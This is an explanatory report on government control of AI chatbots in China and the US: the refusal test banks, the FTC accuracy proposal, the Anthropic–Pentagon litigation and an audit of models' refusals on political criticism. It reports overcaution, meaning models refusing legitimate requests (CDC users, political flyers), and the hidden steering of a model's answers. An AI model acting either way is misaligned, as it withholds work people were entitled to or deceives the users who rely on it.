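A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means any general chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator before release. The company submits its own assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can test the model themselves and require the company to fix it. After launch, a provider that finds forbidden output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. These duties cover every stage where a developer can shape answers, from the training data to the filters.

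The Measures do not specify how a company shows that its model is safe enough. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes a set of security requirements, then in draft, as the supporting document that gives the practical details. The successor to those requirements is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

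The standard relies on banks of test questions. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a provider needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The provider also needs at least 500 legitimate questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. A broader bank, used for monitoring, covers all 31 of the standard's risk categories. A keyword list covers 17 categories and needs weekly updates.

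The limit on refusals means that a model could fail the test if it avoided forbidden statements about the Communist Party by simply refusing every question that mentions it. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the standard's 2024 predecessor, required the legitimate questions to include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore needs a model that discusses these subjects in terms officials accept, which gives the state more control than refusals would. Passing the test does not protect the company afterwards, because the Measures' ban on forbidden content has no 5% allowance.

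The standard is formally less binding than the Measures. The catalogue page *Cybersecurity technology* (2025) lists it as "recommended". The Chinese original, SAMR's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), puts the list of risks and the assessment methods in appendices marked as informative. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. That doubt probably applies less to the political tests, since a company cannot register without an assessment and the standard describes the kind of assessment the regulator expects.

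Under the Measures, Chinese users may report a service that breaks the rules, for example by producing forbidden content. They have no comparable way to object that the rules make a service withhold too much.

### The order on "woke AI" in federal purchasing

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It complains of an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders in images, as Google's Gemini had done in early 2024. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles:

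- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

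The second principle is less neutral than its name suggests. Three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), quote the ideas the order singles out as objectionable: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". The order lists no right-wing counterparts.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on how agencies should apply the principles. It relies on documents rather than a pass rate or a bank of questions. Vendors supply an acceptable use policy, a technical description of the model, user instructions and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as details of post-training or the results of bias tests. The order required the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing their ideological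 judgements, for instance through the system prompt, and to avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable.

Agencies enforce these rules through contracts. New contracts must include the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The guidance also makes compliance material to payment, so a vendor that falsely claims to comply could face a fraud claim.

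A government has to choose its tools by some standard, and even the three advocacy groups accept that the order may well be lawful for models that the government buys. The order also expresses reluctance to regulate models in the private market. But its conditions can also affect a vendor's other customers, and because "ideological" is vague, officials have discretion over companies with a lot of federal revenue to lose. The disclosure option limits this discretion only if agencies accept a candid disclosure from a company they dislike.

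### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has proposed extending similar ideas to the private market. It would rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A second executive order, from December 2025, told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish a proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy" and invited comments until 31 July.

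The FTC's argument starts from the claim that AI companies have implicitly promised consumers, partly through advertising and partly by offering a tool for answering questions, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate output the technology allows. Users rely on this promise. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the commission's figure that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them.

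A company breaks the promise when it steers its model towards an aim that users did not request and would not expect. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) lists the motives that concern the FTC: advancing an ideology, giving in to political or public pressure, and avoiding liability under state law. Ordinary errors, such as a court case the model invents because of the technology's limits, do not count as deception unless the company misrepresented how often they happen.

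Under the FTC's usual test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. Secret steering meets this test because the company omits its aim. A company can avoid liability by disclosing that aim, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The notice would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, even after they have seen the company's advertising. According to the commission's summary, reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the company would have to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones consumers requested or would expect.

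The commission also argues that complying with a state law does not excuse deception, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires deception. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which makes AI companies liable for "discriminatory outcomes caused by their customers' use of their products", according to a passage quoted in Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

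Colorado is a weak example. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the state had already repealed its original, broader rules. The replacement takes effect in January 2027 and covers tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters. According to the three groups' comment, it excludes systems not intended for such decisions, so it would rarely affect a chatbot's answers about politics. It also divides liability for violations of existing bans on discrimination, without creating a new ban, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise supported.

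The FTC's own remedy, disclosure, also weakens its claim to override Colorado's law. Suppose a developer fears liability in Colorado and adjusts a hiring tool to recommend men and women at similar rates. An employer who buys the tool expecting a ranking on merit alone might feel deceived. If the developer tells the employer about the adjustment, it can comply with both laws, so a court need not choose between them. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might still argue that such state laws obstruct the federal one by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. The commission has not identified a change that a company could not disclose, which makes that argument harder to assess.

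The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) does not appear to have become final. Its Federal Register entry still listed it as a proposal on 31 August 2026, and there seems to be no later version.

### Hidden aims and disputed facts

The case for the proposal is strongest when outsiders could not discover a company's aim. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump is a near-perfect example, except that Grok displayed it. Where a model does not reveal such an instruction, the FTC could demand internal records that an output audit would not cover. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people rely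 on them for legal, financial and medical guidance. The rule could even restrain governments, since a company that secretly changed its model's answers to please a president would also be hiding an aim from its users.

Some supporters want to go further. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* describes a comment from America First Legal, a conservative group founded by White House adviser Stephen Miller. The group argues that no reasonable consumer would expect a model advertised as useful and reliable to take mostly liberal positions. But the FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering, and a political lean in a model's answers would not prove that.

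The FTC received more than 300 comments, and CyberScoop found that most were critical, including several from free-market organisations. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that no unaltered, purely factual model exists for a company to return to. A model is not much use without post-training, which involves human choices. The groups compare these choices to a newspaper's editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency ordering any newspaper that put ideology before accuracy to change its practices or print a prominent disclaimer.

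They also dispute the implied promise. The commission cites no survey of what consumers expect, and its footnotes quote xAI advertising "unfiltered answers" while Anthropic advertises a "safe, accurate, and secure" model. People who choose between those products may well know that they differ. The 90% figure does not settle this, since someone can leave an answer unchecked without believing that the company has no agenda. Clay Calvert, in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), calls the FTC's premise speculative and notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. That is a fair criticism of the commission's evidence, but real examples exist, including several from Grok.

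Critics suspect selective enforcement because of how the proposal treats Grok. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, appears more than half a dozen times in the footnotes, often as an example of bias, while Grok appears once. The commission's examples of bad motives, such as "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices", come from one side of American politics. The commission also concedes in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw". The three groups argue that, with a standard this vague, the threat of an expensive investigation could lead a company to change its models' answers even if the FTC would lose in court.

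A disputed fact from their comment shows the boundary between requiring disclosure and having the government judge what is true. The World Health Organization (WHO) committee on vaccine safety reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses (which pool the results of other studies) and concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now describes that conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim". A company's system prompt might tell its model to follow the WHO committee on vaccines, and the model might then tell a parent who asks that vaccines do not cause autism.

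If the company had advertised that its model follows American government health advice, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the prompt and see that they conflict, without taking a position on vaccines. It could bring the same case against a company that promised the WHO's view and secretly followed the CDC's.

If the company had instead advertised only that its model was accurate, the FTC would have to prove deception by showing that the company had steered the model away from accuracy. That would require the commission to decide that the WHO committee is the less accurate guide, a scientific question on which another agency of the same administration had already taken a side. A later administration could use the same power in the opposite direction.

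Disclosure would not solve this problem. The FTC wants companies to make clear that they are putting another objective ahead of the one consumers expect, which is accuracy. So the company could not just state the fact "On vaccines, our model follows the WHO". It would also have to describe the answer it believes to be accurate as a departure from accuracy. The three groups consider this a compelled statement of belief, which American courts rarely allow. Courts are more willing to let the government require plain facts about a product.

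The purchasing order has a similar problem. Its truth-seeking principle favours a direct answer on vaccines, but when the parties disagree about a fact, an official can mistake a direct answer for a partisan one.

A narrower rule, requiring companies to publish their models' instructions and forbidding false statements about them, whatever the subject, would avoid most of these problems. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think that a duty to disclose system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge, because the text already exists and publishing it does not require the company to take a side. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. Disclosure would not reveal a slant that comes from training, but the FTC could at least check that a published prompt is the one in use, because publishing a false prompt is ordinary deception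 and investigators could demand the real one.

### Legal force, courts and exit

Neither American measure forbids a model to criticise the president or his party, while China's Measures ban whole categories of political speech. The two systems also differ greatly in legal force. A Chinese company cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public without registration. Trump's purchasing order binds federal agencies and applies to companies only through contracts they choose to sign.

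The FTC's statement would not bind anyone by itself, even in final form. The agency would have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court that Section 5 covers its conduct. The three groups cite a precedent from the Federal Communications Commission, which published principles for an open internet in 2005 and tried to enforce them in 2008 with an order against the cable company Comcast. An appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because a policy statement cannot give an agency power that Congress has not granted.

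An American company can argue in court that a government demand violates its right to free speech, and Anthropic has sued over its treatment by the Pentagon. Chinese courts work under the Communist Party's leadership and cannot strike down a regulation for violating the constitution's guarantee of free speech.

American courts offer less protection against informal pressure because it leaves a judge little to review. In June 2026, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would create a right to sue federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech, though a company would still have to be willing to sue.

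A developer that rejects China's rules must give up the mainland public, although it can still serve customers abroad. Mainland users cannot easily switch to ChatGPT or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them there. An American developer can refuse federal contracts and keep its other customers, who can choose among many models. The FTC's proposal would make federal rules harder for developers to avoid, because it would apply wherever they sold to American consumers.

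A government can influence what models say even to users in other countries. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Anyone abroad can run them without the Chinese service's filters, but a slant from training stays in the weights until someone retrains the model. Calvert also cites a test by Meta's Oversight Board in which commercial models refused more often to criticise restrictive governments than permissive ones, even though every request came from Australia.

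## United States government pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and the courts

In 2026 the Trump administration used stronger measures against AI developers than its rules on political content, in two disputes that had little to do with how models answer political questions. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work because the company would not allow every lawful use of its model, Claude. Officials also influenced when Anthropic and OpenAI could offer new models to the public.

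### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision.

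These limits were purely contractual. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

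That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses." On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Amodei explained that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address." The new wording might therefore have allowed the surveillance Anthropic feared.

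A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. Hegseth objected to a supplier having "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The objection is serious because the Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Anthropic answers to a board and investors whom voters did not choose. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

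Michael doubted the part about particular operations. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and wrote that this made him wonder whether the company might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

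On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products from its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, treating Anthropic as essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March.

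Competition among developers limited how much Anthropic's refusal hurt the Pentagon. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from," and OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the announcement, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. Having several independent providers protects customers from any one company's terms, but it also makes it easier for a government customer to replace a company that says no.

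### Why two courts disagreed

The formal designation relied on two statutes that had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One went to Judge Rita Lin at the federal district court in San Francisco. The other went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress had given it sole authority to review exclusions under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

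Less than three weeks later, Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the measures before her while the case continued. The text reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* shows that these measures would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from being a defence contractor.

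The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

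On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused the supply chain statute before her. The Pentagon had at first relied on the idea that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after deployment, but by then neither side disputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a hearing in July, its lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. That argument applies to every developer's models, so it doesn't explain why only Anthropic received the label.

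The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought officials' behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential days before he called it a threat, the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards ("we are very close here"), and officials were still discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. Gellis and Masnick (2026) report in *supply chain risk* that she issued a permanent injunction and set aside the Pentagon's action. She also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

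On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit appeals court voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in the majority.

Much of the difference comes from the statutes. The one before Lin defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The 2018 law refers to "any person" and ends its list of threats with "otherwise manipulate." *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, says the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control a product, and "deny" to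 mean decline to grant a function. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks does both, and its reasons are irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but held that they did not settle a case under the broader one. CCIA therefore overstates the disagreement on the statutes when it describes the court as finding "the opposite" of what Lin found.

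The judges also interpreted the evidence about Claude differently. Lin gave weight to the fact that Anthropic could not alter a model already in use. The majority focused on future versions, whose behavior Anthropic shapes, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." It also noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined a similar incident, in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. This is poor evidence of sabotage, but under the majority's test a refusal counts regardless of motive.

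The majority accepted that urgency allowed the Pentagon to act first and hear Anthropic later. It held that any breach of the 2018 law's notice rules was harmless because the Pentagon sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the company's arguments on 3 June. Lin saw no urgency that justified skipping the hearing.

The courts disagree most directly about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which rests on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and acted only once Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority read Hegseth's post denouncing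 the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as still mainly about that refusal.

The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. The majority reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors, which are much harder to explain as the result of a failed negotiation. The courts also applied the burden of proof differently. Lin held that Anthropic had made an initial case and the government had failed to rebut it, whereas the majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion. Even so, the two courts read the same post by Hegseth and reached opposite conclusions about his motive.

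The majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped doing business with Anthropic, but explains less convincingly why the Pentagon also needed a national security label when it could have let the contract lapse. The majority answered that contractors use Claude too, and that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than investigate each of their uses.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without reaching the free speech question. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously," and so covers only subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not mean the law to apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record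 of Congress's debates describes a different kind of threat.

The Pentagon's supporters think the question of motive is irrelevant. Thayer (2026) criticises Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military faces real uncertainty if a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses. If software rejects a commander's order during an operation, the developer's good intentions do not help the commander.

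That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but Henderson's reading still seems better, because the majority's has hardly any natural limit. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and under the majority's reading, a model's refusal to write propaganda for a military campaign abroad might be grounds for excluding its developer. An official would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but courts defer heavily to such findings. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the same label.

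Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than a suspected foreign terrorist organisation. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who urged the court to rehear the case.

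On 20 November, the court had still not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Lin's decision may not last either, since Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was likely to appeal.

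In the meantime, Anthropic has lost less than Hegseth first threatened. In court, the government retreated from his claim that contractors could have no dealings with the company. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in April that contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work on systems the 2018 law covers, but could still use it in their other business.

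### Fable, Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic could still sell Claude to everyone else after losing the Pentagon as a customer, but a government that controls when a model is released can affect every customer at once.

The events that gave officials this influence began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary review of "covered frontier models." *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the order's disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

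Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to take them offline. Export controls restrict what foreign countries and foreign nationals may receive. A company that serves the public online can't easily tell which of its users are foreign, which may be why Americans lost access too.

On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, as a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had requested this and that it had told the government who the partners were. Altman called the limited release "bad news" on social media. He wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green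 light" for a broad launch.

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework for voluntary review but did not publish it, so neither the public nor companies outside the process can read the standards that officials apply.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The president sets the standards for powerful models, influences who gets early access, and decides when the public can use them. The center also argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

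The government has three replies. The cyber risks were real, the review is voluntary, and officials neither approved nor rejected the release of GPT-5.6.

Even the Center for American Progress mostly accepts the point about cyber risks, conceding that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If a model can help strangers break into hospitals or power companies, leaving the release date to its developer is a dangerous form of corporate control. That danger justifies some power to delay a model, but it justifies keeping the criteria secret only where publishing them would help attackers. Much of a framework could be published without helping them, including who reviews a model, for how long, and how a company can object.

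It is harder to judge whether the review is voluntary. OpenAI's announcement describes a request and mentions no threat. The argument that OpenAI was compelled relies on the request coming within two weeks of the controls on Anthropic. OpenAI may also have agreed because it shared the government's worries or wanted good relations with an important customer. One release is not much evidence of a system. The best test would be for a developer to refuse such a request and release its model anyway, but the controls on Anthropic gave other companies a strong reason not to try.

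OpenAI changed its launch plan when officials asked, and Altman's message suggests that general availability depended on reaching an agreement with them. If so, OpenAI was treating the government's agreement as a licence. The claim that officials neither approved nor rejected the release may still be formally accurate, since no law required OpenAI to get permission.

"Licensing without a statute" needs qualifying, because Congress did authorise export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. But it has not authorised a general system for approving AI models before Americans can use them. The administration used its export control power in a new way, which, together with an informal request, had an effect similar to licensing.

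Secrecy makes the arrangement open to abuse. The Center for American Progress gives three hypothetical examples. An administration could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, giving Republicans the better model during the campaign. Officials could hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. They could also quietly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. The article offers no evidence that officials have done any of this, but the public might not find out if they did, because a company that accepted such a deal would have little reason to reveal it.

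### What Anthropic needed in order to fight back

Anthropic had the money and a strong incentive to bring two lawsuits, whereas a start-up that depended on one Pentagon contract would probably have signed. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Groups that included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity filed fifteen briefs supporting it.

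Anthropic could also challenge the government's official reasons. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media, the statutes required a written determination, and the litigation produced Michael's memorandum. Lin could therefore compare what officials had said with what they did. If officials had made their demand in a private call and Anthropic had obeyed, she would have had nothing to compare. OpenAI complied with the request about GPT-5.6, so it had no reason to ask a judge to review that request.

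Anthropic also needed a court with power over the decision. The 2018 law gives an excluded supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit and rules out other judicial review. Export control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the general statute that companies usually use to challenge federal agencies, although they can still bring constitutional claims. Anthropic could therefore contest its exclusion from one customer's systems more easily than an order that made its models unavailable to everyone.

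Users had no comparable route. Under the 2018 law, only a party that the government has notified of an exclusion can petition. That leaves out an official who relied on Claude, as well as the Americans whom Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance was meant to protect. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms, those Americans would have lost that protection without any say. Outsiders could only offer the judges their views, as the American Civil Liberties Union did. The D.C. Circuit turned away two others who tried, one of whom had submitted a single page.

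People who wanted GPT-5.6 in June were in an even weaker position. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case by social media users who accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts, because the users had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. Someone suing over a delayed AI model would face a similar problem, because the company could say the delay was its own choice.

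### Proposed limits on the president's power

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to grant a temporary power to hold back a model, with clear requirements, compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It wants these limits to apply whichever legal authority a president uses, and to cover open-weight models too.

Published criteria would do the most to separate safety from politics, provided they were as narrow as the list of activities in Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed stop authority. The Anthropic cases show how much the wording matters, since the company won because one law refers to "an adversary" and lost partly because another refers to "any person".

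Judicial review would help less if the criteria were vague. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks." Judges who take that approach will seldom overrule a finding about national security, so Congress would have to specify what officials must prove.

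Courts are also slower than product launches. Lin's preliminary injunction took less than three weeks and her final ruling more than five months, while GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to government clearance in 12 days. A short deadline for government review would therefore help a company more in most cases than a right to sue. Once the deadline passed, the company could release its model unless officials had published a reason for extending the delay. The main risk is that testers could run out of time and a dangerous model could be released, so the law would need to allow extensions when testing had found a specific danger.

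A congressional override would be weaker than it sounds. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to reverse an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. If the president were determined to keep a model off the market, Congress would normally need a two-thirds vote in both houses to allow it. It would be more effective to make every restriction expire after a fixed period unless Congress voted to extend it, because inaction would then end the restriction.

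The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. The separate bill by Senators Cruz and Wyden would let AI providers sue when officials coerce them to change what a model says. A request to delay a model would probably fall outside that bill, unless officials made the release date depend on the model's answers.

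## The Oversight Board's test of ten models for political refusals

The courts could examine the government's demands on Anthropic because officials had made them in public. When officials apply pressure privately, or when a model reflects a government's preferences without anyone having requested it, outsiders may have only the model's answers as evidence. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) audits the outputs of ten commercial models. The Board is a group of 20 experts that Meta created to review its decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It wanted to know whether laws against criticising a government affect what models write about that government, even for users in other countries.

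### How the test worked

The Board chose ten places, five that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each place it picked four targets: a named leader, an office such as "the King", an institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

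In March 2026, the researchers sent each model seven requests about every target, five times each. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two invited the model to justify violence or joke about it. The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. They used the API and switched off the cloud companies' extra filters, so they tested the underlying models rather than the chatbot apps that most people use. They collected 13,524 answers, and another 476 attempts failed for technical reasons.

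A model can avoid a request without saying no, so the Board also counted a flyer or limerick with no criticism in it as a refusal. Its staff labelled 1,090 answers by hand and used them to tune seven automatic classifiers, one for each request. They then checked the classifiers against 390 other answers, each labelled separately by two people. The classifiers got 380 right, so their errors were too rare to have produced the main result.

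That result concerns the flyers and limericks. The models refused 34% of these requests when they were about restrictive places and 14% when they were about permissive ones. The Board's text gives separate figures for eight of the ten models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
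| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 refused nearly a quarter of the requests but treated the two groups alike, so a high refusal rate does not by itself suggest deference to repressive governments. A low refusal rate does not prove independence either, because counting refusals will miss a model that answers everything with a slant. Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, and The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, gave Grok 4 a perfect score in its own test on contentious subjects. Yet xAI had repeatedly edited Grok's instructions in ways that changed its political answers.

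### How much evidence ten places provide

The 13,524 answers make the study sound more precise than it is. Only two of the seven requests were for critical material, so the 34% and 14% come from at most 4,000 answers, about 2,000 for each group. If all 4,000 were independent, the margin of error on the 20-point gap would be less than 3 points.

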